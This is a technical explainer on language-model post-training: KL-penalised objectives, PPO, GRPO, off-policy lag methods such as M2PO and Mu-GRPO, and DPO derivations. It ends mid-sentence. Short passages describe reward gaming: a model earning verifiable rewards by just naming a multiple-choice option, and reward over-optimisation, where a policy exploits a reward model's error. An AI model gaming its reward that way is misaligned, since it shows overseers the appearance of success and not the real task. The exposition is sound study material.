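# Off-policy preference optimisation and on-policy reinforcement learning for language models: sample efficiency, diversity and task reward

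## Training a language model against a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Developers then train it to follow instructions, solve problems and write answers that people like. In much of this second stage, called post-training, each response gets a score, or reward, and training then makes high-scoring responses more likely.

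The methods differ in whose responses they learn from. On-policy reinforcement learning uses responses that the current model has just generated. Off-policy methods can use responses from an older copy of the model, another model or a person. The best-known off-policy method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. A newer group of off-policy methods takes its losses from generative flow networks, which sample objects in proportion to a reward. Advocates of off-policy training expect it to need fewer samples and to keep a model's answers more varied, but the trained model may score lower on the task.

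### The policy and its reward

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. A language model fits this definition. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat the text so far as the state, the next token as the action and the finished response as the trajectory. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

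So a policy is a probability distribution over whole responses, and for most of the theory nothing more is needed.

One of the two sources of rewards is a reward model trained on comparisons. In the pipeline that *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$, where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same number to every reward for a prompt doesn't change it.

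A verifiable reward comes from checking the response, usually by extracting its final answer, comparing it with the known answer, and scoring 1 for a match and 0 otherwise (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025, *A Comedy of Estimators*). Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, used both a reward model, which scored replies to chat prompts, and a verifiable reward for maths, from a program that recognises equivalent answers such as 2/4 and 0.5. A model can also earn a verifiable reward without any useful reasoning. Lanchantin and colleagues removed multiple-choice problems from their training data because a model can do this by just naming an option.

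### The KL penalty

If training only maximises average reward, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie, as Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. This would be true even with perfect exploration and a perfect reward function, because the objective does not reward variety.

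The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model from which training starts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) is an early case: its method trains a reward model on human choices and then subtracts a penalty with weight β from the learned reward. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

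The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the policy, of the logarithm of the ratio between each response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference model. It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. If the policy always gives an answer that the reference model gives half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). There are too many possible responses to sum over, so practical systems estimate the divergence from samples.

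Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers.

### The tilted distribution

The penalised problem has an exact solution. Fix one prompt and leave $x$ out of the notation. The quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

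Both terms are averages over the policy's own responses, so they fit under one expectation. Writing $r$ as $\beta\log e^{r/\beta}$ turns the whole thing into a single log-ratio:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}\right].$$

This looks like a KL divergence between the policy and the denominator. It isn't one yet, because the denominator does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing by the partition function $Z$ fixes that:

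$$Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad \pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$ (Gibbs' inequality). So $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum, and $\beta\log Z$ is the best attainable value. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) calls $\pi^*$ the tilted target distribution because it reweights the reference model towards higher reward. Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

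The proof assumes the policy can be any distribution. A real network may be unable to represent $\pi^*$ exactly, and training may end far from it.

DPO and the flow-based methods both start from this formula. DPO solves it for $r$ and trains on differences between two responses, where $Z$ cancels. The flow-based methods keep an estimate of $Z$ and penalise the gap between the policy and the target directly. In neither case does β merely set the strength of a side constraint, since it is part of the definition of the target. A large β holds the policy near the reference model, and a small one, as Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, warns, leaves it free to over-optimise. (Some papers write β for the inverse of this quantity, so that their 5 is 0.2 here.)

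### A worked example

For example, a prompt might have four kinds of answer, where A, B and C are different correct solutions and D is wrong. The reward is a correctness check. With β = 0.2, a correct answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^5$, about 148, before normalisation.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | Weight before normalising | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1 | 74.2 | 0.830 |
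| B | 0.09 | 1 | 13.4 | 0.149 |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.017 |
| D | 0.40 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

Average reward rises from 0.60 to about 0.996 with a divergence of 0.48 nats, so the penalised objective is about 0.90. A policy that always answers A earns a reward of exactly 1, but its divergence is 0.69 nats, which brings its objective down to 0.86. Splitting evenly between A, B and C gives 0.71, because raising C from 1% to a third adds a lot of divergence.

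A, B and C stand in the ratio 50 : 9 : 1 in both the reference model and the tilted distribution. This holds at every β, because equal rewards mean equal multipliers. *SAGE* (2026) objects to KL-penalised training with verifiable rewards on these grounds, arguing that rare correct answers stay rare and that training neglects alternative lines of reasoning. The objection is right about each answer's share of the correct answers, but in this example C does become more likely, by the same factor of 1.66 as A. The tilted distribution preserves the reference model's variety among correct answers without adding to it.

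Without the penalty, every mixture of A, B and C earns the full reward of 1, including the policy that produces only A, so the objective does not determine which of them training should reach. As β shrinks towards zero, however, the optimal policy approaches a single mixture, with probabilities of 0.833, 0.150 and 0.017 for A, B and C. This is the reference model's distribution restricted to correct answers.

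### Source, loss and target

Korbak and colleagues argue for separating the choice of target distribution from the choice of procedure for approximating it. A developer also chooses where the training responses come from, and can make these three choices more or less independently.

The terms on-policy and off-policy describe where the responses come from. Zhao and colleagues distinguish them from offline and online, which describe whether the dataset is fixed or keeps growing. A run can be online and still off-policy if an outdated copy of the model keeps generating new responses. Lanchantin and colleagues use a parameter, $s$, for the number of updates between refreshes of the copy that generates the responses. Training is on-policy at $s=1$, offline at $s=\infty$, and semi-online in between, where they tried values of 5, 10 and 100. In semi-online training, the policy lag (the number of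 updates since the copy was last refreshed) grows until the next refresh.

The loss turns scored responses into an update. A policy-gradient loss raises the log-probability of a sampled response if its reward is above a baseline and lowers it if the reward is below. A pairwise loss widens the gap in log-probability between a preferred response and a rejected one. A squared-error loss moves the policy's log-probability towards the value given by the target.

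The target is the distribution that would minimise the loss. It is either a policy with the highest reward, regardless of how diverse its outputs are, or the tilted distribution. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) classifies training algorithms by their target and the divergence they reduce. In this scheme, even unpenalised reinforcement learning has a target, which is the current model restricted to correct answers. That target changes as the model changes, whereas the tilted distribution stays fixed as long as the reference model and the reward do.

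| Method | Source of responses | Loss | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (proximal policy optimisation) | Current policy, or one a few updates old | Policy gradient with a learned baseline | Tilted distribution with a KL penalty, highest reward without |
| GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) | Same as PPO | Policy gradient with a baseline from a group of responses | Same as PPO, though only roughly |
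| DPO | Fixed set of pairs | Pairwise | Tilted distribution for the reward implied by the pairs |
| Online DPO | Pairs from the current policy | Pairwise | Tilted distribution |
| Trajectory balance | Any source that could produce every response | Squared error | Tilted distribution |

The entry for GRPO is qualified with "roughly" because, according to Shah and colleagues, the usual implementation puts the KL estimate into the loss in a way that biases the gradient, so GRPO does not exactly optimise the objective its formula suggests. The entry for online DPO assumes a fixed reference model. In some runs, Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the model that generates the responses, which also changed the target.

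The entries in the target column differ less than the papers' terminology suggests. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (Bartoldson, Venkatraman et al., 2025) starts from the same penalised objective as PPO and DPO and uses a squared-error loss to target the same optimum. *FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng et al., 2025) contrasts its "distribution matching" with the "reward maximisation" of PPO and GRPO, yet the GRPO formula it prints includes a KL penalty. Matching a distribution can be expected to produce only as much variety as that distribution has. FlowRL's initial target, $e^{r/\beta}$, leaves out the reference model, so if A to D were single responses, the three correct ones would get a third each. The paper then multiplies the reference model back in, which returns the shares to 50 : 9 : 1.

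An experiment that compares offline DPO with on-policy GRPO changes both the source of the training responses and the loss, so either could explain a difference in results. Comparing offline with online DPO comes close to isolating the effect of the source, and comparing online DPO with GRPO comes close to isolating the effect of the loss.

### Sample efficiency, diversity and task reward

"Fewer samples" can refer to human labels, generated responses, model updates or hours, and reducing one does not necessarily reduce the others. For one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues drew 4 completions for each of 25,000 prompts and formed every possible pair, which makes 100,000 responses but 150,000 training pairs. Bartoldson and colleagues report speed-ups of four times or more in wall-clock time by devoting a larger share of their computing to generating responses. The shorter training time does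 not by itself mean that they used fewer samples.

Diversity also has several measures. Entropy, $-\sum\pi\log\pi$, measures how widely a distribution spreads. In the worked example it falls from 0.98 to 0.53 nats, but the fall comes from removing D, and entropy among the correct answers alone stays at 0.50. Counting distinct correct solutions excludes wrong answers such as D, but the count depends on how many samples one draws. For example, eight draws from the tilted distribution include a C only about one time in eight.

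A third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. For independent samples with success rate $p$ it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so the reference model's 0.60 becomes 0.97 at k = 4. Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. The policy that always answers A has a perfect pass@k on this prompt, and its lack of variety would lower the score only on other prompts where its usual approach fails and a rarer one would have worked.

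Task reward is the average score on the job the model is meant to do. The training reward is nearly the same as the task reward when it comes from a sound correctness check, but the two can diverge with a learned reward model.

### Reward over-optimisation

To see how, suppose a reward model replaces the check in the example and makes a single mistake, giving a score of 1.5 to E, a rare wrong answer that takes 0.01 of D's 0.40 probability. Here is how the tilted distribution changes as β falls.

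| β | Average learned score | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 1.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 0.29 |

The learned score rises throughout training. True quality also rises at first, while the policy is mostly reducing D, and then falls as E comes to dominate. This later stage is reward over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines as the regime where raising the learned reward lowers the true one.

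Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and then trained the policy against the smaller models. The 6-billion-parameter model's score for the policy rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the score followed $d(a-b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Larger reward models and more labelled pairs both gave better results.

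Two of their findings complicate the case for the KL penalty. At a given distance from the initial policy, the judge's score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked much like stopping early, though they note that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the top scorer, so equal KL does not mean equal optimisation when the methods differ.

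How far a policy can safely diverge from its starting model depends on the data behind the reward model. Aouad and colleagues derive an upper bound on the true gain that grows like $\sqrt{\min\{K,\log M\}}$, where $K$ is the allowed divergence and $M$ the number of comparisons. Under this bound, doubling the comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats of extra divergence. Their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons and a 70-billion-parameter judge, fit the predicted dependence on $M$ closely ($R^2$ of 0.992 in the main run). A plain logarithm fits almost as well (0.990), so the slow growth is better established than its exact shape. They also selected or reweighted stored responses instead of training a policy, so the results omit any effects that training itself might have.

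DPO also suffers from over-optimisation, although it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by GPT-4's judgements and finds that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also accurately describes DPO-type methods.

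## On-policy policy gradients and the cost of fresh samples

Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises its average reward. To find that direction, they need responses from the current model. Each update changes the model and leaves those responses slightly out of date, so a strictly on-policy method discards them.

### REINFORCE

REINFORCE is the simplest of these methods. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, showed that its updates lie along the gradient of expected reward. Write θ for the model's parameters and set the KL penalty aside. The average reward on a prompt is $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,r(y)$. Since $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, its gradient is

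$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over the model's own responses, so we can estimate it from a batch of samples. Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from every reward $r$ gives the advantage, $r-b$. The subtraction leaves the average unchanged because probabilities sum to one, but a good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy.

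In each training step, the model samples responses to a batch of prompts. A checker or reward model scores them, and subtracting the baseline from each score gives that response's advantage. The update then moves each response's log-probability up or down in proportion to its advantage, and the algorithm discards the batch. In the earlier example with answers A to D, the reference model's average reward is 0.60. With that baseline, a correct answer has an advantage of 0.40 and a wrong one has an advantage of −0.60.

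### Why old responses lose their value

The gradient formula averages over the current policy, $\pi_\theta$, but a stored batch was sampled from an earlier one. Suppose training has moved the example's policy to the tilted distribution, and the next update uses responses stored from the reference model. About 40% of that batch is answer D, which the current model gives less than 1% of the time, so the update would mostly correct a mistake the model now rarely makes.

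Importance sampling can fix this in principle. If an older policy μ wrote the responses, training multiplies each one's contribution by the ratio

$$\rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\mu(y)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t\mid y_{<t})}.$$

The weighted average over μ's responses then equals the plain average over the current policy's responses, as long as μ can produce every response the current policy can. In the example, each correct answer gets a weight of 1.66 and D gets about 0.01, and neither weight is a problem.

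For long responses, however, the weight can be very large or very small because it is a product over tokens. If every token is 1% more likely under the current policy, a 1,000-token response has a weight of $1.01^{1000}$, or about 21,000. If every token is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004.

Real responses mix the two, but this doesn't help much. If each token's ratio is 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average weight is exactly 1, as the theory requires, but a typical 1,000-token response has a weight of about 0.007, and the average squared weight is again about 21,000. A few extremely rare responses with enormous weights bring the average up to 1. An ordinary batch will probably contain none of them, so although the estimate is correct on average, it is almost always badly wrong.

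Some methods avoid the importance ratio between the current and old policies. *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization* (2025), which trains language models that don't write strictly from left to right, replaces the current policy in the numerator with the target distribution, so the weights don't change as the policy is updated. OAPL uses no importance ratios. PPO and GRPO still use them, but compute them separately for each token.

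### PPO and clipping

The aim of PPO was to get several updates out of each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, point out that repeating the plain policy-gradient update on the same data often changes the policy destructively. Their method gives each token its own ratio, $\rho_t$, between its probability under the current policy and under the copy that generated it, and maximises

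$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\right)\right],$$

where $A_t$ is the token's advantage and ε is usually 0.2. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit.

A PPO step starts with sampling and scoring, like a REINFORCE step. A second network, the critic, predicts the reward from the text so far, and this prediction serves as the baseline. PPO then goes through the batch several times in small pieces before discarding it and sampling again.

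On the first update every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect. On later updates, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its ratio drops below 0.8. The minimum makes the limit one-sided, so if the probability of a token with a positive advantage has fallen by half, the update can still raise it.

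Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks with small networks. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 scored 0.82, and using KL penalties instead scored between 0.62 and 0.74. Using neither scored −0.39, which was below zero because of a very bad result on one task.

Clipping has three weaknesses that matter for old data. First, it stops a token's own update from pushing its ratio further past the limit but doesn't pull the ratio back, and because all tokens share parameters, updates for other tokens can carry it well past. Second, a clipped token contributes no gradient, so more of the data goes unused as it ages. Third, and most importantly, clipping applies to each token separately. If each of a response's 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, none is near the limit of 1.2, even though the current policy is about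 21,000 times more likely to produce the whole response than the policy that wrote it. PPO avoids such large weights by leaving out how likely the current policy is to reach each point in the text. The resulting bias is small while the two policies are close but can become large when they aren't.

### GRPO

GRPO, which DeepSeek researchers introduced in the DeepSeekMath paper of 2024, drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ responses to each prompt and compares them with one another:

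$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage, so a sound step in a wrong solution goes down with the rest. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) writes out the full objective, and the loss is its negative:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big\{\min\left(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)A_i\right)-\beta\,\hat D_{i,t}\Big\}\right].$$

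Here $|y_i|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\hat D_{i,t}$ is a per-token estimate of the KL penalty. Many recent maths runs set β to zero.

In a group of 8 responses of which 2 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only 1 of the 8 responses is correct, the advantages are about +2.65 and −0.38, so a correct response is reinforced more strongly when it is rare.

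If all 8 responses in a GRPO group are wrong, or all 8 are correct, every reward equals the group mean and every advantage is zero. On a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time, the chance of no correct answer in 8 tries is $0.95^8$, about 0.66. About two thirds of such groups therefore provide no learning signal, and the model has to generate about 24 responses for each group that does. A group of 64 would have no correct answer only about 4% of the time, but it requires eight times as many responses. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO or REINFORCE because the advantage depends entirely on the comparison within the group.

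The training setup in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects responses with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when it has a full batch of them. This keeps the updates informative, but the compute used to generate responses with zero advantage is still wasted.

Leaving out unanimous groups can also make training more stable. Mroueh, Dupuis and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. On-policy GRPO was unstable and peaked at 45% accuracy, and masking the unanimous groups raised the peak to 50%. The advantages in those groups are already zero, so the benefit presumably comes from removing their KL penalty, which the mask also does.

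### What freshness costs, and how fresh it is

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) trained each model with GRPO on about a million responses over 4,096 updates. Generating the responses took 37% to 67% of the training time, depending on the model. The standard version also stopped 1,024 times to copy the new weights to the generation software and generate another batch. To switch quickly between training and generation, such systems often keep the training data structures in memory during generation, which leaves less memory for generating many responses at once.

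These runs were not strictly on-policy. Most training frameworks generate one large batch of responses and split it into several smaller ones, commonly four, for successive updates. The first update uses fresh responses, but by the fourth, the policy is three updates ahead of the one that generated them. Most GRPO baselines described as "on-policy" are trained this way. In *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026), the average accuracy of GRPO and two of its variants on an 8-billion-parameter model fell as the number of updates per batch rose from 4 to 16, with the total number of updates fixed.

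Asynchronous generation is another source of lag. One set of chips generates responses while another trains the model, and neither waits for the other. This is most useful when responses take a long time to generate, because a trainer that used only fresh responses would then spend most of its time idle. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gives the example of a software-engineering benchmark on which generation can take more than 100 minutes, with over 80 rounds of interaction with the environment.

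Responses can also be slightly off-policy at zero lag, because training and inference software differ. Developers usually generate text with a program built for speed, such as vLLM, and compute updates with another that splits the model across many chips. The two programs do the same arithmetic in different ways, so their rounding errors differ and the same weights give slightly different probabilities. The discrepancy for one token may be tiny, but discrepancies compound over a long response, as the ratios do. Tian and colleagues say training tolerates this mismatch when developers add suitable stabilising techniques. Their method stores the generation software's probabilities, so its ratios reflect the mismatch as well as the lag.

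### A lag of up to ten updates

If a lag of three is normal, a somewhat longer one might be harmless. Mroueh and colleagues distinguish two ways of going off-policy that the literature often treats as one: reusing the same responses for several updates, and sampling new responses from an old copy of the model, which avoids copying the weights each time.

The second approach worked well when the copy of the model that generates samples was refreshed every ten updates. It reached 50% on GSM8K, against 45% for plain on-policy GRPO, though on-policy GRPO with masking also reached 50%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over training was 30.5%, against 30.2% for on-policy training, on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics exam, and 84.7% against 85.2% on MATH-500. Reusing each batch for ten updates made learning slower over one pass through the data and took ten times as much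 compute per pass, so that run was stopped after one pass.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, both versions reached a reward of about 50%, and the one with the older copy ran 1.35 times as fast. That figure is rough because the speeds varied a lot within each run (0.038 ± 0.016 steps per second against 0.028 ± 0.017). The KL divergence from the reference model sometimes spiked in the off-policy run, with no visible harm to the reward.

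Their theory gives a lower bound on how much an update improves the average reward, $R$. Let α be the old copy, $\pi_k$ the current policy, $\pi$ the updated policy and σ the standard deviation of the reward under α. TV is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Then

$$R(\pi)-R(\pi_k)\ \ge\ \frac{R(\pi)-R(\alpha)}{\sigma}-2\,\frac{1-\sigma}{\sigma}\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha)-2\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi_k,\alpha).$$

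The last term is the penalty for lag, and it grows as the current policy moves further from the old copy. The multiplier $(1-\sigma)/\sigma$ in the middle term is 1 for a prompt with a 50% success rate, 3.6 at 5% and 9 at 1%, and it grows without bound as the success rate approaches 0% or 100%. So the argument requires a small lag and prompts of moderate difficulty.

As printed, though, the bound can't guarantee any improvement. With rewards between 0 and 1, $R(\pi)-R(\alpha)$ is at most $\mathrm{TV}(\pi,\alpha)$ and σ is at most ½, so the right-hand side is never positive. The proof still holds with both 2s replaced by 1s, and the bound can then be positive. Neither version gives a reason to expect improvement at lags in the hundreds.

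### Lags in the hundreds

Zheng and colleagues trained six models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, on maths responses stored in a buffer for 256 updates, using each response once. With ordinary GRPO, all six models scored 2.6 to 10.6 percentage points lower, averaged across eight benchmarks, than with fresh responses.

They then removed clipping to find out whether the data or the algorithm was causing the problem. Without clipping, the models at first learned faster from the old responses than clipped GRPO did, in some cases as fast as from fresh ones, but they later collapsed, which is the "prosperity before collapse" of the title. The early gains suggest that the old responses still contained most of what the model needed and that clipping discarded it. On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens at this lag, against 0.05% with fresh responses. These few tokens tended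 to be the ones where the model was least certain, including words like "thus" and "verify" that begin a step of reasoning.

The proposed remedy, M2PO, applies a limit to the batch as a whole. It computes $(\log\rho_t)^2$ for the tokens that ordinary clipping could affect and removes those with the largest values until the average falls to 0.04. On the 32-billion-parameter model, it clipped only 0.06% of tokens. At a lag of 256, M2PO scored higher than GRPO trained on fresh responses on five of the six models and came within half a point on the other.

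The comparison changes both the loss and the age of the data, so it doesn't show that old responses are as good as fresh ones. On the 1.7-billion-parameter model, M2PO scored 36.6% with old responses, while GRPO scored 33.0% with fresh ones. Age is unlikely to have improved the data by that much, so M2PO is probably a better loss on this model, and the right baseline would be M2PO with fresh responses. M2PO collapses if its threshold is too loose and learns less if it is too tight, but a wide range in between works. Most of the other alternatives to clipping tested at this lag became unstable early on.

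### Mu-GRPO

Tian and colleagues used a lag of up to about a thousand updates. Their method, Mu-GRPO, divides training into four stages. At the start of each stage, it freezes the policy and generates about 260,000 responses. It then unloads the generation software and makes 1,024 updates before the next stage. This is semi-online training, as defined earlier, with $s=1024$. The lag within a stage rises from 0 to 1,023, so the typical response is about 500 updates old when it is used.

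They faced the same dilemma as Zheng and colleagues. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, learning levelled off early, and with a relaxed range of 0 to 5, it started well and then collapsed. The collapse followed a sharp fall in the ratios of tokens with negative advantages. Because the lower limit of 0 never takes effect, hundreds of consecutive updates can reduce the probability of the same wrong responses. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also finds that negative-advantage samples dominate the gradient in off-policy training, and that the policy's entropy falls sharply. Policy gradients tend to narrow a model's answers in any case.

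Tian and colleagues then identified which tokens caused the collapse. They marked every token with a negative advantage and a ratio below a threshold such as 0.0001. Removing only the marked tokens did not prevent the collapse, but removing the unmarked tokens that came after the first marked one did.

The reason is the gap in token-level ratios described above. Suppose a wrong response opens with a phrase that the current model almost never uses. Given that opening, the remaining tokens may be about as likely as before, with ratios near 1. GRPO then keeps making full-sized updates on those tokens, even though the model would almost never reach them. The opening does little harm because its tiny ratio shrinks its update.

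Mu-GRPO therefore combines the relaxed range with a veto, which drops a negative-advantage response entirely as soon as any of its tokens falls below the threshold. The veto removed between 0.2% and 4% of tokens on average. These are the results, as average accuracy (%) on five maths benchmarks:

| Model | GRPO, 4 updates per batch | GRPO, 1,024 | M2PO, 1,024 | Mu-GRPO, 1,024 | Hours, GRPO (4) and Mu-GRPO |
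|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.6 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 22.9 | 22.7 and 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3 | 41.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 | 23.7 and 18.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 29.5 | 25.5 | 28.1 | 29.7 | 20.5 and 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.3 | 41.2 | 50.1 | 48.2 | 58.2 and 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 68.6 | 61.9 and 51.3 |

Tian and colleagues report a speed-up of about two times. On DeepSeek-7B, Mu-GRPO reached standard GRPO's accuracy 2.2 times faster. Over complete runs, however, the average speed-up across the five models is 1.53. The largest, 2.25, is for Qwen3-8B, the only model on which Mu-GRPO lost accuracy. Without that model, the average is about 1.35. A separate coding experiment gave a speed-up of 2.16 with nearly equal accuracy (38.6% against 39.3%). Mu-GRPO generated as many responses as standard GRPO in all of these runs, so it reduced only the training time.

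The accuracy gains on three of the models are under one point, too small to support much of a conclusion. A better test of whether the age of the data matters keeps the Mu-GRPO loss and changes only the number of updates per batch. Accuracy on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was 47.7% with 4 updates per batch and 48.0% with 1,024, so with this loss, older data did not measurably reduce that model's accuracy.

When Mu-GRPO was run with asynchronous generation, the trainer's idle time fell from 24.2% to 0.6% and total time from 22.3 to 17.4 hours, with accuracy almost unchanged. The limit on lag was 1,024 updates, but the generators received new weights every 4 updates, so most responses may have been far fresher than the limit required.

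Mu-GRPO still needs some constraint on its ratios and some fresh data. Removing the upper limit of 5 on the ratios cut Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 48.0% to 43.6%, and raising the veto threshold to 0.1 cut it to 45.2%, apparently by discarding useful responses. With the number of updates held at 4,096, accuracy was 46.1% with two stages and 45.7% with a single stage, which is fully offline because the model generates every response before training begins.

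## Direct preference optimisation from fixed pairs

DPO avoids the problem of ageing responses because its loss averages over a fixed dataset rather than over responses sampled from the current policy. Each entry contains a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

### Deriving the loss

The tilted distribution gives the best policy for a known reward. Rafailov and colleagues run the formula backwards, so that the policy gives the reward. Taking logarithms of $\pi^*(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ and rearranging gives

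$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

In the earlier example with β = 0.2, the first term is 0.101 for A and −0.899 for D. Adding $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.899, gives 1 for A and 0 for D, the same rewards as the correctness check.

For a real language model $Z$ has too many terms to compute, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When we substitute the formula for both rewards, the two copies of $\beta\log Z$ cancel:

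$$p(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right).$$

This equation connects the optimal policy to people's choices without mentioning a reward. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and adjusts its parameters to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Write $h$ for the margin, which measures how far training has raised the preferred response relative to the rejected one:

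$$h=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\beta h)\right].$$

Lambert writes this loss in four lines of code. For each pair, the loss requires only the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and under the reference model.

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ works as an implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function takes this form once we subtract a suitable constant for each prompt. The subtraction leaves the preferences unchanged and makes $Z=1$.

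The gradient of the loss is

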